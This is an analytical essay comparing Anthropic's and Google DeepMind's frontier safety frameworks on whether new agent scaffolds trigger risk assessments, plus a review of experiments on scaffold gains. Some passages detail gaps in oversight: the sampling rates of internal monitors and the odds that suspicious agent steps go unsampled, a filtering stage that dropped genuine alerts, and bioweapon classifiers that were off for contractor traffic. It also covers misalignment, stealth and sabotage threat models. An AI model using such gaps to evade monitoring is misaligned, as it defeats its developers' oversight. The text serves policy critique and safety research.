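A Risk Report must cover every model Anthropic has released to the public by a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It must also cover a model in internal use if Anthropic determines that the model could pose misalignment or automated research risks significantly beyond those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model Anthropic deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

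The minimum scope for internal models depends on how Anthropic uses them. If Anthropic put many copies of an old, unreported internal model to work on research without supervision, the model would come into scope even though its weights had not changed. Anthropic also writes that a report covers the risks of its "models and actions", and launching an agent is an action. But most of the required contents, including evaluations and safeguards, apply to each "in-scope model", and no rule brings a new product into scope in its own right.

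Between reports, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis of an individual model in two situations. One is when it publicly releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. On the ordinary reading, an agent built on an already analysed model would not meet this condition, because the underlying model is the same. The agent could meet it only if the scaffold counted as part of the "model".

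The other situation concerns internal deployment and is defined by risk rather than capability. Anthropic must publish within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model could pose misalignment or automated research risks that significantly exceed those it has already analysed. New access can make an old model riskier, so a change in the system might be enough to trigger this requirement. However, Anthropic sets no deadline for making the determination.

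Anthropic could have used risk as the criterion for public releases too, which would have covered an agent with unusually broad permissions. It probably chose capability because one model can appear in many products, from a chat window to Claude Code, and developers can compare two models more easily than they can estimate the risks of every product. As a result, a new product built on an existing model isn't analyzed promptly.

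Anthropic's system cards follow the same approach. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. That conclusion is useful for deciding whether a new model needs a fresh analysis, but it is little help in judging whether a weaker model might be riskier because more people rely on it or because it has more access.

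The rules for internal models have narrowed since version 3.0. That version covered an internal model if it could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models, under any of the thresholds. Version 3.4 considers only risks from misalignment and automated research, and compares the model with those in an earlier report. An internal model with unusual biological abilities but no greater risk of those two kinds could therefore fall outside the required scope until its release.

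### Tests, safeguards and the final decision

In Version 3.4, Anthropic promises capability and alignment evaluations for each in-scope model and "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk. The policy has no equivalent of the old clause on scaffolding, and Anthropic no longer promises that testing will match the resources of a realistic attacker. A test without tools might meet the literal requirement for an evaluation, but it would be hard to call that significant effort when the threshold concerns autonomous action.

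The policy deals with systems much more directly in its treatment of safeguards. For each threat, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, which include deployment controls as well as training and security. The policy's industry recommendations treat misuse through "product surfaces" separately from theft of the weights. At the highest capability level, the policy adds that a developer must account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products.

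Anthropic also promises to keep to the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. It should make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. These commitments could matter for agents, but as with OpenAI's Safeguards Reports, whether giving an assistant a shell counts as such a change depends on whether the report relied on the assistant not having one.

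The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each report and decide whether development and deployment plans may go ahead. The officer also approves relevant deployment decisions between reports and interprets the policy in unclear cases. Someone therefore has the authority to stop a dangerous agent, as OpenAI's leadership does, but a scaffold change alone does not require a product team to ask for a decision.

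### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August 14 covers the period to July 15 and deals with misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It discusses two unreleased models, Model 1 and Model 2. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest earlier model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. A framework that covered only products for sale would have excluded Model 2.

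In the analysis of misalignment, the basic unit is smaller than a model. Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of "a specific computation performed by a model in a given context". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the definition and largely approves of it. Anthropic then divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each kind, it factors the risk into three quantities:

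risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Under the formula, risk can rise even when a model's weights stay the same. Suppose a new agent's permissions make the possible harm five times as large, and the share that safeguards fail to prevent rises from 10% to 40% because the monitors were designed for chat. The risk is then 5 × 4 = 20 times as high, even if misalignment is no more probable. Misalignment may well be more probable too, because an agent encounters contexts that a chat assistant never does.

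thezvi objects that the formula is true by definition and that nobody knows how to measure its terms. That is a fair limit on how much confidence the formula can give. It is still a useful checklist for a new product, since it has a separate place for the harm that tools make possible and for the safeguards around them.

To assess how well models can automate research, Anthropic used CoBench, a test built from problems its own staff had solved. A model has to find the root cause of each problem, and Anthropic leaves out those that the earlier Mythos Preview could handle reliably. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would represent a model that could fully replace its research staff. The test is closer to real work than exam questions are, but finding the cause of a problem is only part of a researcher's job.

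Anthropic concluded that its models had not crossed the threshold for automated research, though SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company was less confident about this than before. The conclusion depends partly on how much AI has sped up the company's work, so it concerns the models together with the tools and people around them.

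The account of Anthropic's internal safeguards is more clearly about systems. One monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.6, checks every completion with extended reasoning that most internal users generate through the most common agent scaffolds. It also checks 5% of other completions with extended reasoning that show signs of tool use. A separate sample covers 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use. The same weights can therefore be monitored much more closely in one scaffold than in another.

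If an agent takes 20 suspicious steps and the monitor samples each one independently at a 5% rate, the chance of sampling at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. At a 0.2% rate, it is about 4%. The monitor still has to recognise the problem, and a second stage filters out most of the alarms before people see them. thezvi notes that in two of Anthropic's tests, this stage removed most of the genuine cases along with the false ones.

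Anthropic also reviews a model before deploying it widely inside the company. For Model 2, the review included a limited deployment in places with better controls. It was much shorter than the review for a Risk Report, consisted mostly of discussions among the people responsible, and relied largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. Still, a staged deployment tests how the model behaves with real colleagues and permissions, which laboratory evaluations cannot do.

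Anthropic runs classifiers (separate AI filters) to block help with making biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on traffic from the company's contractors. The same models had the filters elsewhere, so a safeguard listed for a model protected only some of the routes to it.

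The report's main conclusions cover much more than the model itself, but none of them assesses whether a single product, such as a new version of Claude Code, is acceptably safe. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, after security incidents during its own tests. It also distinguishes internal from external use and considers catastrophic harm from external use less likely.

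A shorter analysis of Mythos Preview from earlier in 2026 also mixes models and systems. It covers one model, but Anthropic describes the threat as a model with "access to powerful affordances within an organization". Anthropic can therefore reason about systems when it writes an analysis, but it is unclear whether a change to a system will lead it to write one.

### Outside assessments of version 3

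METR's reviews mainly concern the quality of Anthropic's arguments. For the first Risk Report, in February, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. That conclusion rested on a survey of 16 staff. Their answers partly reflect the whole system, because they judge the model as they use it, with the company's tools. But answers from 16 of the developer's own employees are weak evidence for a claim about catastrophic risk, and can go out of date as soon as the tools improve.

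The review of the August report was based on less information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who have only the report can judge whether an argument about monitoring makes sense, but they cannot independently check which scaffolds the monitor covers. A METR staff member separately attacked the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

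Version 3.4 requires a full outside review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in overseeing the policy, can request one at other times. It had not done so for the August report, and thezvi thinks it should next time.

The same commentary criticises the choice of threats. Anthropic's table has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although they are among the most obvious things an agent with a shell could do. The misalignment analysis also leaves out sloppy work and honest mistakes. Anthropic would answer that it reserves the policy for the most severe harms and handles others elsewhere. This is reasonable for a misdirected email, but less so for large failures in which many agents each do something that seems harmless, because a badly configured system can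 contribute to a catastrophe that nobody intended.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees flexibility as the basic principle of the new version and argues that the rewrite broke promises on which people had relied. Anthropic's case for flexibility is strongest on the subject of scaffolds, because a list of tests from 2024 would have been a poor guide to the agents of 2026. It doesn't justify leaving out a trigger for new systems, though. Anthropic could promise to look again whenever an agent gets substantially more access, without specifying the tests.

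METR has piloted an assessment of whole companies. It examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI rather than assessing one model at a time, according to URIBurner's summary of the pilot, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. This approach suits a threshold based on reliance and access, because both are facts about an organisation. But it needs the company's cooperation, and it would not cover customers who deploy agents themselves.

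### The running example under version 3.4

Suppose Anthropic had analysed the model in the running example when it released the chat assistant, and the model had scored 45% in the best scaffold available. The agent now scores 60%. On the ordinary reading, launching the agent would not require an analysis between Risk Reports, because Anthropic has not released a more capable model. The next report would have to cover the model anyway, because it is in public use.

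An agent launched on July 16, 2026, would have missed the August report's coverage date by one day. The next report could come as late as February 14, 2027, six months after August 14, so the agent could be on sale for about seven months before a report had to take account of it. An agent launched just before a coverage date might be on sale for only a few weeks before that.

Anthropic's eventual report would have to discuss the model's capabilities, its safeguards and anything else material to the risk. A popular agent with a shell and email would be hard to leave out of an honest report. But Anthropic does not promise to rerun the old tests in the new scaffold, so it could repeat the 45% score and describe the agent's safeguards without ever finding out that the model now scores 60%. Version 2.2 was better on this point because it would have called for a new assessment within six months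 of the last one, and a score above the threshold would have required stronger safeguards.

Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, so safeguards against a biological danger might already be in place. Someone would still need to check that the classifiers ran on the agent's traffic, including the commands it writes and the messages it exchanges with copies of itself.

If Anthropic instead kept the agent for its own staff, a hundred copies with access to its training code might pose a much greater risk of sabotage than the chat assistant, even with the same weights. If Anthropic determined that they did, it would have 30 days to publish an analysis. If it sold the same agent to a government department that gave it equally sensitive access, the clause on internal deployment would not apply, and the analysis could wait for the next Risk Report.

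## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appears to be 3.1, dated April 17. Google DeepMind ties assessment more closely to the model's weights than OpenAI or Anthropic does. It assesses a model before first releasing it, and again if further training has changed what the model can do. But it also acknowledges more plainly than the other two that some dangers come from systems rather than from models alone.

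Google sets Critical Capability Levels for abilities that could lead to severe harm. In version 3.1 it added Tracked Capability Levels for significant but not severe harm. The levels cover four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined area for AI research and misalignment. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, a checkable argument that Google has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

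### The substantial-modification test

In the glossary, Google counts checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at some stage of training) and versions as the same model if their "base capabilities stem primarily from the same foundational training run". Under this definition, a chat model and a version that Google later fine-tuned for coding would normally be one model. Google still promises additional testing of new versions.

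Before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, Google carries out a "critical capability assessment", its full test against the capability levels. Before it releases a later version, it determines whether there has been a "substantial modification". It requires another full assessment if two conditions hold:

1. The version has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance.
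2. Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks.

Suppose a critical level corresponds to a score of 50%. A version that improved from 10% to 20% might meet the first condition but would probably fail the second, because it would still be far from the level. A version that improved from 40% to 48% could meet both, although its gain was smaller.

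Google looks for such changes with a quicker check, typically at the end of a post-training run (the training that follows the foundational run). Staff compare the new checkpoint with the last one that had a full assessment, considering its provenance, its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run lighter versions of the dangerous-capability tests. These lighter tests help with the circularity also found in OpenAI's clause on unexpected increases, since Google's example of a material increase is a version that reaches a critical level for the first time.

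All of this concerns versions of the model. Google's procedure looks for changes after a training run ends. When a developer adds a shell and a browser to old weights, no training run ends and there is no new checkpoint to compare, so the procedure does not prompt anyone to ask whether the resulting agent meets both conditions. One could argue that the agent is itself a "version", since the glossary does not require two versions to have different weights, and it might then meet them.

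Google's best defence is that it tries to test for future agents in advance. It seeks to evaluate models with scaffolding, extra computing power at the time of use, and other aids, to assess the systems "that will likely be produced with the model". If Google predicts those systems well, the first assessment already covers the agent. It should be fairly good at predicting its own products, since it plans them. It will be worse at predicting the tools customers connect a year later, and no rule requires it to test again when a prediction is wrong.

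Google designs its alert thresholds to flag a model that might reach a critical level before its next full assessment, which provides some margin for error. But a model whose weights stay the same may never be fully assessed again, so it is hard to know how large the margin should be. Google says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress is fast enough to make the margin inadequate. This could include progress in scaffolds, though Google does not commit to a date.

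### How the trigger changed

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced version 1.0 on May 17, 2024. In that version, Google aimed to evaluate its models with every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The compute trigger, like OpenAI's, would have missed a new scaffold. The fine-tuning trigger was closer to Anthropic's early rule, though Anthropic also counted other improvements in elicitation.

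Version 1.0 had autonomy as one of its four risk areas, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. Version 3.1 has no separate area for autonomy, much as OpenAI stopped tracking "Model Autonomy" as a category. Version 2.0, from February 2025, addressed deceptive alignment, in which an AI only appears to share its developer's aims. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* summarises the approach as detection and monitoring. Version 3.1 covers part of this concern in its Tracked Capability Level for stealth.

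By September 2025, Google DeepMind had dropped the fixed schedule. In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company promised a further risk assessment if a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, because such a change might alter the model's risks or undermine the reasons for accepting them. In version 3.1, the company made part of this reasoning the second condition for a full assessment, so a material improvement is no longer enough by itself to require one.

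Under version 3.0, Google's duty to reassess a model ended when Google retired it or deployed a more capable one. Version 3.1 removed this cutoff, which is an improvement for agents built on older models. A company may well run agents on such models because agents use so much text and older models are cheaper.

The rule on scaffolds also changed slightly. In version 3.0, Google sought to equip the model with scaffolding to make it "more likely" that testers were also assessing future systems. In version 3.1, it added computing power at the time of use to these aids and tied the choice of aids to the threats being tested. A cyber evaluation should therefore use the tools a cyberattack would need. This makes the tests more relevant to misuse, but they may include fewer of the ordinary tools an office agent has, such as email and a calendar.

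### Thresholds that depend on the setting

Google DeepMind defines critical levels as those at which "frontier AI models or systems" may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. But it sets each level by identifying the minimal capabilities "a model must possess" to cause the harm. Including "systems" in the definition allows a model with tools to count as having reached a level, but does not require Google DeepMind to test each system.

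Most of the misuse levels concern the help a model gives people. A model reaches the cyber level, for example, if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to produce additional expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. A model could give more help with a better scaffold and the same weights, so this kind of threshold works reasonably well for agents if someone tests them.

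The Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness depends more directly on the system. Google describes situational awareness as the ability to discover and use relevant details of the deployment setting, and stealth as the ability to circumvent basic oversight. A model reaches the level if, without additional safeguards, Google cannot rule out that these abilities would let it significantly undermine human control. An agent with shell access can discover much more about its setting than a chat assistant can, and it has more ways to evade a monitor.

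Google's framework sets two critical levels for AI research. A model reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. It reaches the acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate as a result.

Read literally, the definition of the acceleration level excludes any model that nobody has used, however capable it is. The same model could later reach the level without further training if Google gave it to enough researchers with good enough tools. Anthropic's threshold for automated research also depends partly on observed progress, but Anthropic includes expected progress too.

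A threshold of this kind measures what Google is worried about directly, instead of using a benchmark as a substitute. But the evidence comes late. By the time Google can show that a model has accelerated progress, the model has already been in use without the safeguards that the level calls for. The alert threshold is meant to reduce this delay. Google can also use information about its own research progress to judge whether it is near either level, so the assessment need not wait for a benchmark result.

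### Workflows and the security of the weights

Google recommends a minimum security level for model weights at each critical level. The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which higher numbers mean protection against more capable attackers. For the acceleration level, Google recommends Security Level 3, which may include measures to stop anyone from accessing the weights alone. For the automation level, it recommends Security Level 4, which may also include isolating the weights and strengthening data-centre security.

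In its reasoning for Level 3, Google sees a case for strong protection because someone who stole a model at the acceleration level could use it to develop still more powerful models, with possibly lasting consequences. But Google expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It concludes that the weights matter less overall, and that this counts against security measures that would substantially slow innovation.

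The premise is plausible because a model speeds up research more when it can run experiments, read the company's code and use the results of earlier work, and a thief who takes only the weights gets none of these things. But the conclusion depends on how well the thief can replace what is missing.

Let H be the harm a thief could do with both the weights and Google's workflows, and let s be the share of that harm the thief could do with the weights and workflows of their own. Suppose that stronger security would reduce the probability of theft by d, at a cost of C in the same units as the harm. The extra security is worth having if:

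d × s × H > C

This example uses invented values of H = 100, d = 0.1 and C = 4. If the thief can fully replace Google's workflows, s is 1 and the security prevents 10 units of expected harm, which exceeds its cost of 4. If s is 0.6, it prevents 6 units and is still worth the cost. If s is 0.3, it prevents only 3 units and is not worth the cost. Google's premise shows that s is probably below 1, but in this example its conclusion holds only if s is below 0.4, and Google gives no estimate of s.

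The share is likely to be highest for the most dangerous thieves. A rival AI company, or a state with a serious AI laboratory, already has researchers, computing power and its own research tools. A small criminal group has little of this, but it is also less likely to defeat Level 3 security. Google's argument therefore applies least to rival companies and states, which are the attackers Level 4's extra protection is most useful against.

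A thief can also keep improving the scaffold long after the theft. Google warns elsewhere in the framework that outsiders may put much more effort into bringing out a model's capabilities than Google's own testers do. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect any other group to put in significantly more effort than Google. This exception partly supports Google's case, but a competent rival could put in less effort than Google and still get most of the benefit.

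A thief might also take the workflows. Google defines security mitigations as measures to stop people from stealing or tampering with the weights, and it sets no security level for the code and tools around them. If the workflows account for much of the danger, Google has a reason to protect them too. If a thief took both the weights and the workflows, s would be close to 1.

Google makes no similar allowance at the automation level, where it thinks someone with the weights and enough computing power could make very rapid progress. That is consistent if a model able to replace a research team can also build its own workflows. But models will presumably get better at building workflows gradually, and Google's recommendation stays at Level 3 until they reach the automation level.

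Google's premise matters at least as much for testing as for security. If acceleration comes from models integrated with workflows, a major new workflow is a good reason to reassess an old model. Google uses the premise to argue for less costly security but does not add new workflows to the conditions that trigger an assessment.

### Internal and external deployment

Google DeepMind distinguishes deployments by who can use the model and, for some internal uses, by what they use it for. The table shows how the requirements differ.

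| Deployment | Who uses the model, and for what | What Google requires |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk external | Particular outside groups, in a small private release | Google may skip the full assessment if its reviewers would accept the remaining risk even with the model at a capability level |
| Other external | The public or other outside users | A full assessment before a new model's first release, and a review of safeguards if the model has reached any level |
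| High-risk internal | Google's employees, for uses that could enable severe threats, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research | A review of safeguards if the model has reached a level for AI research or misalignment |
| Other internal | Google's employees, for anything else | No review of deployment safeguards under the framework |

For external releases, "low-risk" mostly means small and private. This standard is sensible for chat, since a few trusted testers can ask only a limited number of questions. It is less reliable for agents, because one trusted company could give a hundred agents access to its network. Google's reviewers can refuse to treat such a release as low-risk, but the definition does not mention permissions.

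Google defines high-risk internal deployment by how a model is used. Version 3.0 of the framework had required safeguards for "large scale internal deployment" of models at the AI research level. The change is an improvement for dangers that depend on what a model can access. The newer wording can cover ten agents working on security infrastructure, which the older wording might have missed, and may not cover thousands of employees using a model to draft documents.

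For models that reach these levels, Google's possible safeguards include limiting affordances, monitoring, auditing and alignment training. Only alignment training necessarily changes the weights. Reviewers must then judge whether the safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm from "the proposed deployment" to an acceptable level, so at this stage Google assesses something close to a system.

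A model gets this review only if it has reached a capability level, and the only full assessment with a fixed deadline is due before the first external deployment. Google says it manages risk "as appropriate" throughout development, and its checks after post-training may lead to an earlier assessment. But an internal model could in principle begin automating research before anyone has fully tested it for stealth. OpenAI lists significant internal agents among its covered deployments, and Anthropic includes models used for large-scale autonomous research in its Risk Reports.

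Google also does not name the people who make these decisions. It refers only to "the appropriate governance function", while OpenAI identifies its Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Officer. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the tracked levels and stronger security but calls the new governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. For agents, this matters most when it is unclear whether a new product needs an assessment, because outsiders do not know whom to hold responsible for that decision.

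### Assessments in practice

Google publishes a model card, a short document on a model's design and testing, for each of its main models. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, includes one for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use but none for Spark or Antigravity, two products through which people use Gemini models. Antigravity is a program in which agents write software.

The assessment relevant to those two products is in the card for a model they use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists six distribution channels, including Spark in the Gemini app, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and Antigravity. The card recommends the model for "agentic workflows", among other uses, but gives only one set of framework results for all six channels.

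Google found that the model had reached no tracked or critical level, though it did reach the alert thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the weapons tests, some experts obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios. Google still placed the model below the critical level because average scores were modest and experts had to explicitly steer it to get some details.

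In an agent, a good scaffold can supply some of the steering the model needs, for example by dividing a task into steps and sending the model back to fill in missing details. It cannot supply an expert's knowledge of which details are missing, so Google's conclusion may well be right. But the conclusion would be more convincing for Antigravity or Spark if the card also described the scaffold used in the tests.

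Google's finding on AI research raises a similar issue. The model could complete individual coding tasks but could not chain them into a complete research workflow without human help. Chaining tasks is one function of a scaffold's control logic, so the result clearly depends on more than the weights, although a weak model that cannot recover from its mistakes will still fail in a good scaffold.

A new model version can substantially change an agent's performance on general benchmarks. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 85.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a command-line shell, up from 78.0% for version 3.6. On OSWorld-2.0, which tests computer use, the score rose from 33.8% to 47.9%. Google's procedure is well suited to catching gains like these because they came with a new model version.

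Google also releases new versions quickly. According to the index, the cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash date from July 21, August 13 and September 2, 2026. If a product moves to each new version, its weights are never more than a few weeks old, so the lack of a trigger for new tools matters less. It still matters for customers who stay on an old version, and for tools that Google adds between releases.

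Outside observers have worried about gaps in reporting even when the weights change. After Google published the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a spokesperson told Fortune that fuller safety reports would come "once per model family". A critic feared that Google would stop publishing separate results for versions fine-tuned for areas such as coding or cybersecurity. The Gemini 3.7 Flash card is some evidence against this, because it includes separate framework results for that model and Google promises a fuller report in it.

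Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, also assesses a single model. It has sections on elicitation and outside testing, and covers several safeguards outside the model's weights, such as monitoring after launch, enforcement against accounts and a trusted-access programme called Fairwind. As in OpenAI's framework, the capability assessment centres on the model, while the safeguards belong largely to the system.

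For AI research, Google adds what it calls a holistic assessment. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. These findings concern how Google does research with its models, which is the right kind of evidence for a threshold that depends on whether a model "has been used" to accelerate progress. The findings could change if Google adopted a new internal workflow, even with Argon unchanged.

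### The running example under version 3.1

If Google had built the chat assistant and later turned it into an agent, the result would depend heavily on how well the original testers had anticipated the agent. Suppose they had tested the model with a good shell and browser, and it had scored 60%, above the invented critical level of 50%. Google would then have needed a safety case before releasing the chat assistant. The agent would arguably be a new external deployment of a model at a critical level, so reviewers would have to accept its remaining risk, including the risk from its new permissions, before launch.

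If the model had scored 45% in the best scaffold at the time, and the alert threshold was 40%, Google would have had to assess how close the model was to the critical level and prepare a response plan. The plan might add safeguards, but Google could also decide that the risk was acceptable and raise the alert threshold. Under the framework, a model below every tracked and critical level poses an acceptable risk for further deployment.

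Months later, the agent scores 60% with the same weights. On the ordinary reading of the substantial-modification test, Google has no new version to assess and can launch the agent without learning of this score. Monitoring after release might reveal the problem, or Google might choose to test again because scaffolds had improved. OpenAI's framework would call for new tests before launch, and Anthropic's would call for coverage in a Risk Report within about seven months, but Google sets no comparable deadline.

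If Google instead fine-tuned the model to use the shell more reliably, the end of that training run would normally prompt a check for new capabilities. If the model was already past its alert threshold and showed a large gain on agent benchmarks, a full assessment should follow. The agent with slightly altered weights would therefore get more scrutiny than one that gained the same abilities from a better scaffold.

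If Google kept the agent for its own staff and ran a hundred copies to automate AI research, that would be a high-risk internal deployment. But Google would have to review the safeguards only if the model had already reached a capability level for AI research or misalignment. If the copies then made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, the model would reach the acceleration level through use alone, and Google would need a safety case for a deployment already under way.

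## Experiments on how much a scaffold changes what a model can do

The gaps in the three frameworks matter only if a new scaffold can raise an old model's score. The running example assumes a rise from 45% to 60%. Researchers have measured rises at least that large, but have also found many cases where one competent scaffold did about as well as another. The large gains mostly came from replacing a scaffold that limited the model or from letting the model work for longer.

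### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques that improve a model after its main training, including tools, better prompts and scaffolds. Ten extra points on a maths test are hard to compare with ten on a general-knowledge quiz. They therefore converted each gain into the extra training compute that would have produced it, and called the result the compute-equivalent gain:

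compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that does equally well without the technique.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a small language model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. Its training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. GPT-3, which had no such tools, took about 3.1 × 10²³, or about 20.7 times as many. Toolformer still outperformed GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning used only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

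The same tools helped much less on other tasks. Toolformer gained more than 7 points in question answering but did not improve significantly in translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system.

The clearest estimate of a scaffold's effect is for an agent program that searches through possible actions and learns from failed attempts. With this program, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a programming test, although GPT-4 had only a simple prompt with a few examples. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train, so the scaffold's gain was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. The scaffold also made each answer about 80 times as expensive to produce.

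Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, but Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. The measure also does not work for tasks that a bare model cannot do at all, such as running a chemistry experiment, because no realistic amount of extra training would let a model operate equipment it is not connected to.

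These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues already found that one of the techniques, asking a model to reason step by step, produced smaller gains with newer models. Developers have since trained models to reason and use tools before release, so some of what a scaffold added in 2023 is now part of the model itself.

### Reruns as a yardstick

A model can get different scores on the same test because its answers are partly random. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which scores from ten runs of one unchanged coding agent differed by up to 6 percentage points. If a researcher runs two scaffolds once each and finds a 4-point gap, the gap may be due entirely to chance.

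Liu and Han compared the effect of changing the scaffold with the effect of running the test again. They tested seven models in three scaffolds: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. Their main test was SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real problems in open-source software.

On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model changed the result on 26%.

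Four of the models also attempted a larger set of 445 tasks, which allowed twelve comparisons between pairs of scaffolds. In eight, the 90% confidence interval ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2).

The results for one of the models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, show that a single run can mislead. In the first run on the larger set, its three scores were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, which was statistically significant. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

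Liu and Han did find some real effects, but they depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds, probably because it did not let the model continue an answer that had reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent (90% interval 7 to 23).

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found a similar null result with a different measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The paper compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding agents with METR's general-purpose scaffolds. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe,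 which generates several possible actions and has copies of the model rate them.

Neither difference was statistically significant. METR resampled its results many times to see how much they depended on chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR also gave Opus 4.5 four times as much text to work with in Claude Code, and the model's time horizon barely changed.

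Despite these results, the commercial products may still be better for their customers, because people usually check in on Claude Code and Codex as they work, while METR's agents had to finish alone. METR also described its connections to the two products as "still rough around the edges".

Newer versions of a scaffold are not necessarily better either. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier (2026) tested 35 successive releases of one coding scaffold with the same model. The later releases used nearly twice as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) without a corresponding gain in quality. *BankerToolBench* (2026) compared three scaffolds on investment banking tasks, each with Claude Opus 4.6 and with GPT-5.2. The choice of scaffold had a fairly modest effect on the quality of the work but a substantial effect on how long it took.

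### Cases with large differences

Changing the scaffold nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a test in which an agent has to reproduce the findings of scientific papers from their code and data. The model scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the test's standard scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the test's organisers, reports that the researcher Nicholas Carlini got 78% from the same model in a scaffold based on Claude Code. The score rose to 95% when the organisers corrected grading errors that had marked some right answers wrong.

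The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives only one run for each of these scores. The percentages correspond to 19 and 35 tasks out of 45, and a gap of 16 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. The organisers also noted that an older model, Opus 4.1, did better in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code. That gap was only four tasks, so it could easily disappear in a rerun.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) reported 21,730 task attempts by agents built on nine models, across nine benchmarks including CORE-Bench. On some benchmarks, they compared a specialised scaffold with their own general one. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

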